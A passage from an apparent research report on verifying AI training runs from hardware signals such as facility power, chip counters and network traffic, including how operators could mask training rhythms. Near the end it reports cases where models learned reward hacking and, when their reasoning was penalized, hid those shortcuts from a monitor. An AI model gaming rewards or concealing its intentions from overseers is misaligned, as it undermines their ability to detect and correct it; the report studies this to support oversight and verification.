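With this threshold, the tracker found every run with a typical drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99 percent of runs at 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz. In a run with about one step a second, a slowdown of tens of percent is a drift of a few tenths of a hertz. The tracker found all runs with that much drift, while the fixed-frequency test missed most of them.

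For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues computed a nearly optimal test that uses the average spectra of both kinds of simulated facility, which a real verifier wouldn't have. The test detected every run, so the tracker was at most 4 percentage points short of the best possible result on these simulations.

A verifier could set the threshold using the facility's own power records from a period known to include no large training run. This calibration period would need its own safeguards, because if the operator secretly trained a model during it, the threshold would be too high and later training would be harder to detect.

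### What the meter must record

The minimum given earlier was two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The limit on averaging follows from a short formula. A meter that reports the average power over τ seconds preserves this fraction of a swing at frequency f:

fraction preserved = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging power readings over half a second preserves 64 percent of the swing in a 1 Hz rhythm, but averaging over a full second removes the swing because each reading covers exactly one cycle. In the simulations, detection fell from 94 percent with half-second averaging to 32 percent with one-second averaging.

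The detector still found nearly every run at two readings a second, but it found only 33 percent at one reading a second. It did no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

A meter that takes two readings a second can directly follow rhythms only up to 1 Hz. Faster rhythms still appear, but at a false frequency. For example, a 1.3 Hz rhythm appears at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker can find it. However, some meters filter out fast variations to prevent this. A meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full search range.

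The equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power system that removed at least 90 percent of the variation near 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent. Removing half of the variation made almost no difference.

Grid instruments can easily record fast enough. Cheerla describes synchronized recorders that report 30 or 60 times a second. But an operator's own monitoring may be too slow. The Meta system that Ardestani and colleagues describe reads critical electrical equipment every three seconds at best.

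### From five-minute windows to a verdict on a run

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a data centre doing only permitted work would trigger about three false alarms a day. Large training runs last for weeks, so the verifier can combine many windows before accusing anyone.

Kimpson and colleagues start by comparing each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows in which the dominant job was inference:

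p = (1 + number of those scores that are at least as high) / 5,001

A small p means that inference rarely scores so high. The test converts it into a measure of evidence:

e = 1 / (2√p)

If the facility is doing only permitted work, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e averages about 1. The test multiplies the e-values of successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. The product behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game, which has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever growing a thousandfold, however long the gambler plays. A verifier can therefore check the product after every window without raising the false-alarm rate.

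A typical inference window has a p-value of 0.5 and an e-value of about 0.7, which lowers the running product of e-values. A window that outscores all 5,000 comparisons has an e-value of about 35. If the first two windows both do this, their e-values multiply to about 1,250, so a strong rhythm could trigger an alarm after ten minutes.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 days without a large training run and got three false alarms, or 0.15 percent, which is consistent with the intended 0.1 percent. The guarantee assumes that false alarms occur independently, so, as with the single-chip detectors, it fails if the same permitted job or piece of equipment keeps triggering them. Here, that would happen if its power draw had a steady rhythm in the same range.

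An operator can also try to hide the rhythm. In the hardest case that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the operator varied the amount of work in each training step, and 13 percent of runs went undetected after a full day of observation. This variation increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 percent, but they measured the increase on a model with only 30 million weights, so it could be quite different for a frontier model.

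### How far to trust the simulations

Ko and Zhu based most of the settings in the model of training on published measurements, and researchers from Amazon Web Services and Meta told them that its output matched their experience. But Ko and Zhu could compare the model with public power records only qualitatively.

The inference model has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues did not check it against any measured records. A large service has many servers whose fluctuations partly cancel out, so its total power might be steadier than in the model, which would make training easier to detect. But its power might also have regular patterns that the model leaves out, which would cause false alarms. The false-alarm rate is therefore less certain than the detection rate.

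Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, but its power varied by only about 0.4 percent with the rhythm of training. A single chip doesn't pause to exchange gradients with other chips, and those pauses are what make the rhythm strong in a large run. The multi-server recordings by Vercellino and colleagues would allow a better partial test, but they come from the chips' own sensors, so they couldn't show how much of the rhythm reaches a building's meter.

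### Training outside the search range

Some ordinary training runs may be too slow for the detector. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that training steps take one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. Part of this range lies below the detector's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The earlier fine-tuning example, with a four-second step (0.25 Hz), would also fall below it. Choukse and colleagues mention even slower cycles, lasting tens of seconds.

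A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Each frame would have to last about 48 seconds to capture as many cycles of a ten-second step as the current frames capture at 0.3 Hz. A five-minute record would then contain only 11 overlapping frames, so the verifier would probably need longer records.

The method also depends on synchronous training, in which the chips wait for one another at every step. Asynchronous training may have no shared rhythm to detect. Choukse and colleagues note that known asynchronous methods can make a model less accurate or slow its learning, but they still urge developers to explore less synchronous training because it would put less strain on the grid.

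### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Smoothing may be a bigger problem for the verifier, because operators have legitimate reasons to use it. In *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, Fuller warns that periodic changes in a data centre's power can drive oscillations in the grid. His utility, Southern Company, limits these changes to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. This limit makes the rhythm smaller but doesn't require the operator to remove it.

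Meta smooths the power with software that runs useless calculations in the gaps between real ones. Ardestani and colleagues report that it can draw up to 800 watts per chip, and that it completely removed the pulses of a large training job while slowing the work by less than 3 percent. The tracker might still detect a pulse that is too weak to see on a graph, though. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated filling the pauses with extra power, the tracker found every run at every setting they tried.

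NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a built-in alternative that keeps power above a chosen floor. Choukse and colleagues say that the floor can be at most 90 percent of the chip's rated power and that short peaks can exceed the rating by 10 percent. Swings of about a fifth of the rated power therefore remain possible. In their simulation, the highest floor increased energy use by 10.5 percent.

Energy storage could remove the rhythm without wasting so much power. It would charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. If communication takes 0.3 seconds of each one-second cycle in the *EasyRider* example, the average power is 26.6 megawatts, and the storage must absorb 19.6 megawatts for 0.3 seconds. That is only about 6 megajoules, or 1.6 kilowatt-hours, for all 50,000 chips, but the equipment must handle almost 20 megawatts and withstand more than 80,000 cycles a day.

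Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load. They suggest placing a meter between the store and the chips, where the rhythm is still present, or on the store itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either would work with a large battery that serves a whole building or a row of racks. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage. If every rack had its own storage, the verifier would have to install meters inside the racks.

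## Telling the kinds of training apart

To enforce a rule about training methods, a verifier must determine whether a training run is pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL). No published study appears to have tested a detector on this task. Judging by how the methods load the hardware, RL and LoRA should often be recognizable when nobody is hiding them. Pretraining and full fine-tuning should be much harder to tell apart because the chips perform the same operations in both.

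### What the published recordings contain

A detector can learn to separate only the kinds of work that researchers have recorded and labelled. The 867 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded consist of 180 of ordinary supervised training, 72 in which every chip held its own copy of the model, 152 in which the chips divided a model of 7 to 70 billion weights among them, 42 of LoRA and 421 of disguised training. None of these groups is RL. The groups mostly describe how the work was spread over the chips and give little information about the stage of training. The supervised group, for example, includes both training GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and fine-tuning BERT, another language model. All 867 runs have the same label in the detector's training data.

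Gargiulo and Kulp labelled their recordings more finely, but their detector also pools them. Each run started from the finished weights of a published model, so their collection contains no pretraining from scratch. The largest collection, *LLM-PowerTrace*, uses 1,788 fine-tuning runs to represent training in general. This is reasonable for studying the load on a power supply, but it leaves out the contrast between kinds of training that a verifier would need. Ansari reports that classifiers built from the older MIT Supercloud dataset identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but that result also treats training as a single class.

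Sharma and colleagues measured the energy use of RL runs on H100 and GB200 chips in several layouts. In their tests of automatic clock control, they read each chip's power five times a second. They were studying how to save energy, so they did not record pretraining or fine-tuning on the same chips for comparison.

| Collection | Signal | Kinds of training | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters | Supervised training and fine-tuning, LoRA, disguised training | Partly; pooled by the detector |
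| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, gradient accumulation | Yes; pooled by the detector |
| *LLM-PowerTrace* | Chip power | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, QLoRA | Yes; no detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | Large training runs, fine-tuning | Yes; not tested against each other |
| Sharma and colleagues | Chip power and energy | RL | RL only |

QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the fixed weights in 4-bit numbers to save memory.

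### A test based on rhythm alone

The simulated data at least allow a rough calculation. Following Ko and Zhu, Kimpson and colleagues assume that large training runs complete 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second and fine-tuning runs 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose a verifier measures 0.6 steps a second, both kinds of run are equally common, and every rate within a band is equally likely. The fine-tuning band is 0.4 wide, so its probability density is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The training band is 1 wide, so its density is 1. By Bayes' rule:

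P(fine-tuning, given 0.6 steps a second) = 2.5 / (2.5 + 1) = 71%

The best rule is to call every run below 0.7 steps a second fine-tuning. It labels every fine-tuning run correctly but mislabels the pretraining runs between 0.5 and 0.7, which are a fifth of all pretraining runs. Its overall error rate is 10 percent. Ko and Zhu note that developers often fine-tune more frequently than they pretrain. If there were ten fine-tuning runs for every pretraining run, the probability that a run at 0.6 steps a second is fine-tuning would rise to 96 percent, but the rule would still mislabel a fifth of the pretraining runs.

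The real error would probably be much larger than 10 percent, because the two bands come from different sources rather than a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. Ko and Zhu based the training band on reports from grid monitors that linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second, and the fine-tuning band on server measurements. They adjusted the server measurements because fast variations partly cancel out across many chips. The gap between the bands may therefore reflect the different instruments.

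The rhythm of a run follows from a simple formula:

steps per second = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per batch

In the Olmo example, pretraining on 1,024 chips with batches of 4 million tokens takes two seconds per step, and fine-tuning on 64 chips with batches of half a million tokens takes four. If the operator moved the fine-tuning run to 256 chips and each chip worked at the same speed, a step would take one second, which is in the middle of the assumed training band. Pretraining on 512 chips would take four seconds per step, which is too slow for either band. The formula for step time doesn't include the purpose of the run. Fine-tuning usually uses smaller batches, which shorten each step, but it also uses fewer chips, which lengthen it.

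The rule also mislabels measured runs. Gargiulo and Kulp fine-tuned three models with gradient accumulation on one chip. The steps took 1.06 to 1.24 seconds, or 0.81 to 0.94 steps a second, so the rule would label all three runs as pretraining. *EasyRider* describes large training runs in which power drops every few seconds, at the end of each step. The rule would label many of those as fine-tuning.

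In their simulation, Ko and Zhu also assume that power falls by about 30 percent between the compute phases of a training run and by about 80 percent in fine-tuning. They allow only small random variation, so a verifier who could isolate a single run would almost never confuse the two. But *EasyRider* reports drops of 80 to 95 percent for large training clusters, while the average power of the Olmo pretraining runs suggests much smaller drops. The size of the drop seems to depend on how well the engineers overlapped computation with communication.

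Ko and Zhu also describe a late phase of fine-tuning in which power stays high and steady, and they attribute this to a lower learning rate. This explanation is doubtful because the learning rate is a number that multiplies each update, and lowering it doesn't change the operations the chip performs.

### Power, memory and run length

Average power is no better a guide. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* recordings, larger models, bigger batches and longer texts raised a chip's power draw until it approached the hardware's limit. Beyond that point, extra work mainly made the run take longer. Large runs of any kind therefore tend to draw similar amounts of power.

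Other features of the power record depend on the operator's settings. Power fell to a plateau whenever the software saved a checkpoint, and the operator chooses how often to save. Vercellino and colleagues found that the same image-generation training job spent more time in each evaluation phase when it ran on fewer servers. A detector built from a few examples of each kind of training could easily treat differences in these settings as differences in training method.

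Memory use can help distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning of the same model. In the 32-billion-weight example, the weights and training state take up 67 gigabytes with LoRA and 512 gigabytes with full fine-tuning. But full training of a model with about 4 billion weights would also need 67 gigabytes, so the verifier must find out the model's size some other way. Memory use doesn't distinguish pretraining from full fine-tuning, since both need the same training state.

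Run length is more useful because it can rule out some kinds of training. Suppose a verifier saw 1,024 chips training a model the size of the larger Olmo, and the developer divided compute among the stages in similar proportions. After one day, the run would have used about 24,600 chip-hours, more than any Olmo stage mentioned earlier except RL and the main pretraining run. After four days, it would also have passed RL, which took 95,900 chip-hours.

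This reasoning works in only one direction, because a run that stops after ten hours could be fine-tuning or a failed attempt at pretraining. The proportions are also specific to one developer, and a company that spends more on RL would have RL runs as long as its pretraining runs. A larger model takes more chip-hours at every stage, so the verifier again needs to know the model's size.

### Job type and layout from network traffic

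Network traffic can supply some of these missing facts. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) reconstructed training jobs from records that network switches already collect. These records list when each transfer started, which chips it connected, its size and how long it took. They built the system for a cloud company that rents out chips and can't look inside its customers' jobs.

The method starts by grouping chips that exchange data, since chips in different jobs do not need to communicate. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so the software also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. In a test on 2,880 chips, the software needed one minute of records to find 19 separate training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the people who ran them.

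The software then works out how each job divides its work. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a copy of the model, and the groups combine their gradients at the end of every step. In pipeline parallelism, chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results along. Pipeline transfers between two chips are all the same size, while the much larger gradient exchanges are split into transfers of several sizes. To tell them apart, the software finds the long pauses between steps and counts the different transfer sizes within each step.

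The software then corrects mistakes by checking for consistency. If chip A shares gradients with chip B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group. On five jobs with 1,024 chips each, this raised accuracy from 96 to 100 percent with one minute of records. Since every step ends with a gradient exchange, the software can also time the steps. In a test on another 1,024-chip job, its timeline was within 0.3 percent of the job's logs.

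A verifier could take this further than Jiang and colleagues did. If each server in the Olmo example sends 127 gigabytes during a gradient exchange, the gradients take up about half of that, which implies a model with 32 billion weights. If 1,024 H100s work at 40 percent of their rated speed for two seconds, they perform about 8 × 10^17 operations. Dividing by 6N gives a batch of roughly 4 million tokens. The verifier would then know the approximate sizes of the model and the batch and, after a few weeks, of the whole run.

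Those figures can make pretraining much more or less likely, but they still describe scale. They can also mislead, because LoRA on the 32-billion-weight model produces gradients as small as those from full training of a 160-million-weight model. A memory reading would help tell the two apart, since the small model needs only 2.6 gigabytes of training state.

The accuracy figures are for cooperative users on a platform used only for training, so the software never had to separate training from inference. It also assumes that a job's communication pattern stays fixed and that each step ends with a gradient exchange. RL breaks part of this assumption because the chips that generate rollouts never share gradients. The software would probably still group them with the training chips, because deliveries of new weights would link the two. A verifier could look for jobs in which only some of the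 chips share gradients, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Other researchers have used traffic to identify a model's architecture in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange updates over a network. *FLARE* (2025) separates two families of neural network by their wireless traffic, which comes in large, sparse bursts for one and smaller, more regular updates for the other. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) also reports distinct patterns, but notes that its small sample probably led to overfitting. Both papers support the idea that traffic reflects what a job computes. However, their results may not extend to telling pretraining from fine-tuning, because these perform the same operations on a given model, while different architectures perform different ones.

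### Looking for reinforcement learning

RL has the most distinctive cycle, with minutes of generation followed by a burst of training, but existing detectors are poorly suited to finding it. The facility-level detector examines five minutes at a time, but it searches for rhythms of roughly one cycle a second, far faster than the RL cycle. The single-chip detectors mostly classify windows of 5 to 30 seconds, which would look like inference during generation and like ordinary training during the training phase. If separate chips did the generating, a detector would probably label their work as inference the whole time, which would be correct for each chip but would not reveal that the job was training a model. To recognize RL, a verifier would have to combine results over an hour or more and across all the chips involved.

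The share of time spent in each phase of the cycle varies widely. In *CTRL*, Yang, Li and Wen (2026) timed eight synchronous RL jobs on three types of chip and found that generation took between 32 and 71 percent of each step. The job with the lowest share used short programming problems with answers averaging 70 tokens. It spent 47 percent of its time on training and related calculations and 21 percent on switching between phases. A detector designed to look for steps made up mostly of generation would have missed it.

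The length of the cycle also changes as the model's answers get longer or shorter, which might help to identify RL. Sharma and colleagues tried to predict the speed of later steps from earlier ones, with the chips' settings unchanged. For a 49-billion-weight model, the median error was 5.3 percent, which fell to 0.3 percent when they accounted for the number of tokens and the longest answer. For a smaller model on similar chips, the error was only 1.6 percent before that adjustment. Pretraining can vary by that much in a day because of temperature, so this irregularity would be convincing evidence of RL only in some runs.

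The chips' behavior when new weights arrive might be a better sign. In one of the designs Sharma and colleagues tested, the chips pause partway through their answers, load the new weights and reprocess all the text written so far, because the cached results came from the old weights. All the generating chips should therefore receive data and then show a burst of prefill at about the same time. A company serving users would have little reason to do this every few minutes.

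Slow cycles alone are weak evidence, because inference can have them too. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* recordings, when a fixed number of requests started together and had similar output lengths, they finished together. New requests then replaced them, and power rose and fell with each batch.

### How ordinary engineering blurs the phases

Developers are working to remove the waiting that makes RL easy to recognize. In asynchronous RL, the generating chips produce the next rollouts while the training chips update the model using earlier ones. The rollouts therefore come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and developers usually limit how many versions behind it can be. When generation and training overlap well, neither group of chips waits long, and the slow alternation between them weakens or disappears.

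Yang and colleagues go further by running both jobs on the same chip at the same time. The jobs complement each other because rollouts mostly wait for memory while training mostly needs arithmetic. On H100s, the tensor cores were busy 10 percent of the time during rollouts, 56 percent during training and 51 percent when both ran together. A verifier watching tensor core activity would struggle to distinguish the combined job from ordinary training.

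The same design makes memory use a weaker sign of training, because it keeps the optimizer's running averages in the host computer and brings the model's weights onto the chip a few layers at a time. For a 14-billion-weight model on four H100s, the full training state would have needed 55 gibibytes per chip (a gibibyte is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte), while the layers in use needed only 5.4. But the weights then have to move repeatedly between the host and the chip. Two of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari read measure that traffic, so the traffic may become a sign of training instead.

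Operators would have a good reason to adopt it anyway, because on four-chip servers it processed 1.11 to 2.24 times as many tokens a second as the better of the two asynchronous systems the researchers compared it with.

Rollouts can also run on chips that are serving users. In the ROSE study, Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic and found that the serving chips used only 19 percent of their computing capacity on average. Their system uses the spare capacity for rollouts while giving priority to users' requests. It trained 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed number of chips. To a sensor, the serving chips would appear to be handling more user traffic. The weights pass through a relay between the training and serving clusters, so a traffic monitor may find no direct connection between the two.

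Saving energy can hide or expose the pattern. In all four asynchronous runs with automatic clock control, Sharma and colleagues found it best to slow only the training chips, from a peak of 1,980 megahertz to between about 1,000 and 1,425. The slower work filled time the chips would otherwise have spent waiting, which should turn short bursts of high power into longer, lower ones. In some runs with separate groups of chips, however, the software also cut the clocks of waiting chips to 345 megahertz, which deepens the gaps between bursts and should make the cycle easier to see.

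*WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the end of the rollout phase, when only a few long answers remain and the chips are mostly idle. Its software predicts the next several tokens from earlier rollouts, and the model checks all the predictions in one pass. The chip then performs more operations each time it reads the weights, so the end of the phase should look less like ordinary decoding.

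The same researchers give reasons to expect that synchronous RL will remain in use. Asynchronous training can be less reliable because the model learns from outdated rollouts, and early batches tend to contain too many short answers because those finish first. Asynchronous systems are also harder to debug. Many RL runs may therefore keep a visible cycle, but a verifier couldn't treat the absence of one as evidence that a run wasn't RL.

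### Continued pretraining and fine-tuning

Even noise-free signals can't always distinguish pretraining from full fine-tuning, because the two can involve the same computation. Developers often continue pretraining a finished model on a smaller set of documents, such as medical papers or computer code. If they fine-tuned the same model on the same documents, the chips would do the same work. The two names describe different intentions, and companies may define them differently.

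Fine-tuning on questions and answers differs slightly, because developers usually count only errors in the answer toward the loss. But the model still has to process the question, and standard software runs the forward and backward passes over every token, setting the errors on the question to zero.

A rule that treats the two differently would therefore have to define them by something other than their names, such as the amount of computation or the weights at the start of the run. The draft treaty discussed earlier, for example, counts any further training of an existing model as post-training. Sensors could help measure the computation. The size of the file loaded at the start is a weaker clue, because a checkpoint saved without the optimizer's averages would be no larger than a finished model.

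### An experiment that would settle it

A first test would cost almost nothing because Gargiulo and Kulp have released their recordings, which include 170 each of full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation on the same 17 models. Anyone could retrain their detector to separate these three classes and test it on models left out of the training data. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The result would show whether a fast current signal can distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA and gradient accumulation, but the test would not cover RL.

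The larger question needs new recordings in which the kind of training varies while everything else stays as similar as possible. The experiment could cover eight kinds:

- pretraining from random weights
- continued pretraining
- full supervised fine-tuning
- LoRA
- direct preference optimization
- synchronous RL
- asynchronous RL on separate chips
- RL with both jobs sharing each chip

The researchers would run each kind of training on the same models, perhaps with 8 and 32 billion weights. Otherwise a detector could appear to recognize fine-tuning when it was only detecting smaller models. They would also vary the batch size and number of chips so that pretraining and fine-tuning runs had overlapping ranges of step times. They would not need to finish a pretraining run, because an hour from the beginning and an hour from a later checkpoint would capture the same repeated step.

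Testing the eight kinds with two model sizes, three software packages, three combinations of batch size and chip count, and two repeats would require 288 runs. If each run lasted an hour on 32 chips, they would use 9,216 chip-hours, about the same as the single Olmo fine-tuning run. Ordinary inference, including large overnight batches, would add to that total but is essential as a comparison for RL.

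RL packages differ in how they schedule rollouts and deliver weights, so a detector could learn patterns specific to one package. The researchers should build the detector with recordings from two packages, test it on the third, and repeat this until each package has been left out. They should do the same with model families and, if possible, chip types.

The chip's counters, a current probe, the network switches and a power meter on the servers' supply should all record the same runs, which would show how much each one adds. The experiment needs more than one chip, because many of the clues to RL lie in how groups of chips relate to each other. An hour of recording should capture several complete RL cycles if the researchers cap the length of the model's answers.

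The main result should be a table showing how often the detector mistakes each kind of training for each of the others, calculated for whole runs. Overall accuracy could hide a complete failure to tell one pair apart. The study should also report these error rates after five minutes, fifteen minutes and an hour of observation, since a verifier may need to act before a run ends.

The researchers could check the experiment itself by running continued pretraining and fine-tuning on the same text, packed into the same blocks and with every token counting toward the loss. No detector should then tell the two apart correctly more than half the time. A better score would mean that the detector had picked up an accidental difference in the set-up, such as the order of the runs or the temperature of the room.

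With 36 runs of each kind, even a perfect score would show only that the error rate for that kind was below about 8 percent, by the rule of thumb used earlier. The true uncertainty would be larger because the runs would include just 18 different set-ups per kind. This would be enough data to find out whether the distinctions exist, but a treaty that allowed only one false alarm in a thousand would require far more.

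The detector might work well on familiar software and fail on the package left out. In that case, a verifier would need labelled examples from each operator's own system. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator could give the verifier temporary access to its code, so that the verifier could collect these examples by recording known jobs on the hardware it would later monitor.

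## What hardware signals reveal about the objective

A verifier who correctly identifies a run as reinforcement learning (RL) still does not know what behaviour it rewards. An objective's form is the calculation that turns the model's outputs into a training signal, and its content is the behaviour that this calculation favours. Hardware signals can give some evidence of the form, because certain objectives need extra models or extra passes over the data. They give very little evidence of the content, because a developer who rewards honest answers can run exactly the same operations as one who rewards convincing lies.

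No published study appears to have tried to identify a reward from hardware signals, so the case against this being possible rests on the mathematics of training and experiments on related questions.

### Extra models and extra passes

In the earlier example of an RL step, 64 H100s take a little over six minutes to generate 17 million tokens with a 32-billion-weight model and train on them. Several common objectives would add work to that step.

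The largest addition is the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO). If the critic is as large as the main model, predicting the rewards takes 2N operations per token and training the critic takes another 6N. At the Olmo speed, this adds about three minutes to the step. The critic also has its own training state and optimizer updates, so it should be the easiest of these extra models to detect.

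A reward model, which scores the finished rollouts, and the reference model each need only a forward pass over the same tokens. For the reward model, this takes about 45 seconds if it has 32 billion weights and 11 seconds if it has 8 billion. An observer who saw two passes of equal length couldn't easily tell which model was which. A much shorter pass would probably come from a reward model, because the reference model is normally the same size as the trained one. If a program scores the answers, for example by running tests on code, the scoring may not use the AI chip at all.

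Memory use is a less reliable clue. Yang and colleagues built a system that loads weights onto the chip a few layers at a time and uses the same space for the reference model and the trained one, so a reading of the chip's memory would not show how many models the job uses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, explains that the model does not have to generate text during this training, so the trace has no rollout phase. The trace does usually have a forward pass through a reference model before each training pass. A forward-only pass with no generation before it would suggest preference training. But the developer can run the reference model over the whole dataset in advance and store two numbers for each pair, and the remaining work is then the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

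DPO also shows that the form of training is a poor guide to its goal. Like RL from human feedback, it trains a model to produce the answers people prefer, and the paper reports that it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did. So a verifier who established that a run included no RL would not have ruled out training toward the same goal.

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Suppose the student has N = 32 billion weights and the teacher has 320 billion. For each token, the teacher's forward pass takes 20N operations and the student's training takes 6N. More than three-quarters of the operations are then forward passes through a model that never changes, which is an unusual pattern.

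The network traffic could also be unusual. Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. If a teacher on separate chips sent a 16-bit probability for every entry in that vocabulary, it would send about 300 kilobytes per token of text, or 1.2 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens, compared with only 64 gigabytes for the student's gradients. Developers can avoid most of this traffic by sending probabilities for only the few dozen most likely tokens. They can also have the teacher write its answers weeks earlier, in which case the student's run is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

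### One number per token

The content of an objective affects the computation at a single point, which is easiest to see by comparing two gradients. For supervised training, the gradient of the loss is:

supervised gradient = −(1/T) × Σₜ ∇ ln p(xₜ)

For the simplest kind of RL, known as policy-gradient training, it is:

policy gradient = −(1/T) × Σₜ Aₜ ∇ ln p(xₜ)

In both formulas, T is the number of tokens, Σₜ is the sum over them, and p(xₜ) is the probability the model gives token t after reading the text before it. ∇ is the derivative with respect to every weight. The formulas differ only in Aₜ, the advantage, which is positive if the token belongs to an answer that scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. Supervised training is the special case in which every Aₜ equals 1.

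PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adjust the formula for how far a token's probability has moved since the model generated that token, and they often add a penalty for departing from the reference model. In the usual versions, both adjustments change only the number that multiplies the token's gradient.

The backward pass begins at the model's output with an array of errors, one for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying the loss by the advantage Aₜ scales this array. The chip then performs the same matrix multiplications on arrays of the same shape, whatever the value of Aₜ. Training the 32-billion-weight model takes about 192 billion operations per token, and multiplying by the advantage adds about one.

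Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt, and a scoring program gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the first answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If the developer reverses the reward, the first answer has −1.73 and the others 0.58. Training then makes the model less likely to give the first answer instead of more likely, but the chip follows the same schedule.

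At four bytes each, the reward scores for all 1,024 answers in the example take up about 4 kilobytes, compared with 136 megabytes for the text and its probabilities. A network tap could in principle capture the scores if the operator didn't encrypt them, but a verifier would still need to read the answers to work out what was being rewarded.

The same formula covers most of the objectives described so far:

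| Objective | Number that multiplies each token's gradient | Extra work in the trace | How a developer can avoid the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | None | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 in the answer, usually 0 in the question | None | – |
| PPO | Advantage, estimated with a critic | Rollouts, training a critic | Switch to GRPO |
| GRPO | Score relative to the group | Rollouts, often a reference pass | Drop the reference model |
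| DPO | Positive in the better answer, negative in the other | Reference pass without rollouts | Compute the reference probabilities in advance |
| Distillation from a teacher's text | 1 | Teacher's generation | Generate the text in advance |

Distillation from the teacher's full probabilities gives the student a target for every entry in the vocabulary, so it doesn't fit the table exactly, but the array of errors still has the same shape.

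Sensors therefore cannot detect some of the choices that matter most for rules on training. For example, the discount factor, which is central to the proposed ban on long-term planning agents, affects training only by changing the advantages. In DPO, a developer can reverse the objective by swapping the preference labels on each pair.

### Rewards that change how the model writes

Identical schedules are guaranteed only when the rollouts are the same. Over many steps, a reward changes what the model writes, and some of those changes affect the hardware's activity. A reward for short answers should gradually shorten the generation phase, and a reward for long ones should lengthen it, so reversing either reward would eventually be visible. A reward for using more tools would probably also be visible, since the model would stop more often to read their results.

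Answer length might also hint at the subject of the training. When Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model to reason step by step, its answers averaged about 8,500 tokens on mathematics problems and 2,400 on programming problems, although the length cap was also lower for programming. But other choices affect length more. On the same mathematics problems, an 8-billion-weight model set to reason at length produced twelve times as many tokens per step as one of the same size without that setting. A verifier would have to know about such choices to learn anything about the subject from length, and it still would not know which answers the training favoured.

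### Two rewards that went wrong

A mistake by developers shows how much a model's training objective can change without an obvious effect on the hardware. Researchers at OpenAI were using RL to make a language model continue text in a chosen style, such as a positive tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while it learned to be as negative as possible.

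The broken run needed the same rollouts, reference pass and training pass as a correct one. A power meter could have distinguished the two only by any difference in length between negative and positive text. Anyone who read a few of the model's outputs would have seen the problem.

The second case is more recent and much subtler. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61 percent, but signs of hacking in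 the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

If a model did the scoring, a verifier might have noticed that it took longer in the run where its input included the reasoning. Suppose reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the tokens in the 17-million-token example, and the scoring model has 32 billion weights. Scoring would take 45 seconds with the reasoning and about 5 seconds without it. But scoring could also take 45 seconds if the model rewards clear reasoning, or if it processes long answers that contain no reasoning.

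*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, describes a deliberate version of this set-up, in which a model checked the agents' reasoning for signs of hacking and its verdict was part of the reward. With light optimization, the agents became more capable and better aligned. With too much, they learned to hide their intentions and still hacked at a significant rate. A sensor might detect the monitor's forward passes, but it couldn't detect how heavily the verdict counts toward the reward, because that weight is another number that doesn't affect the schedule. Hardware signals alone therefore couldn't be used to enforce a rule against penalizing a model's reasoning, even though breaking that rule could make the model harder to oversee.

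### Runs that learn nothing

An even more basic question is whether a trace can show that a model is learning anything at all. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with simulated power records. They built three detectors that separated ordinary training from inference perfectly, set each to a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and applied them to five loads that do not train a model:

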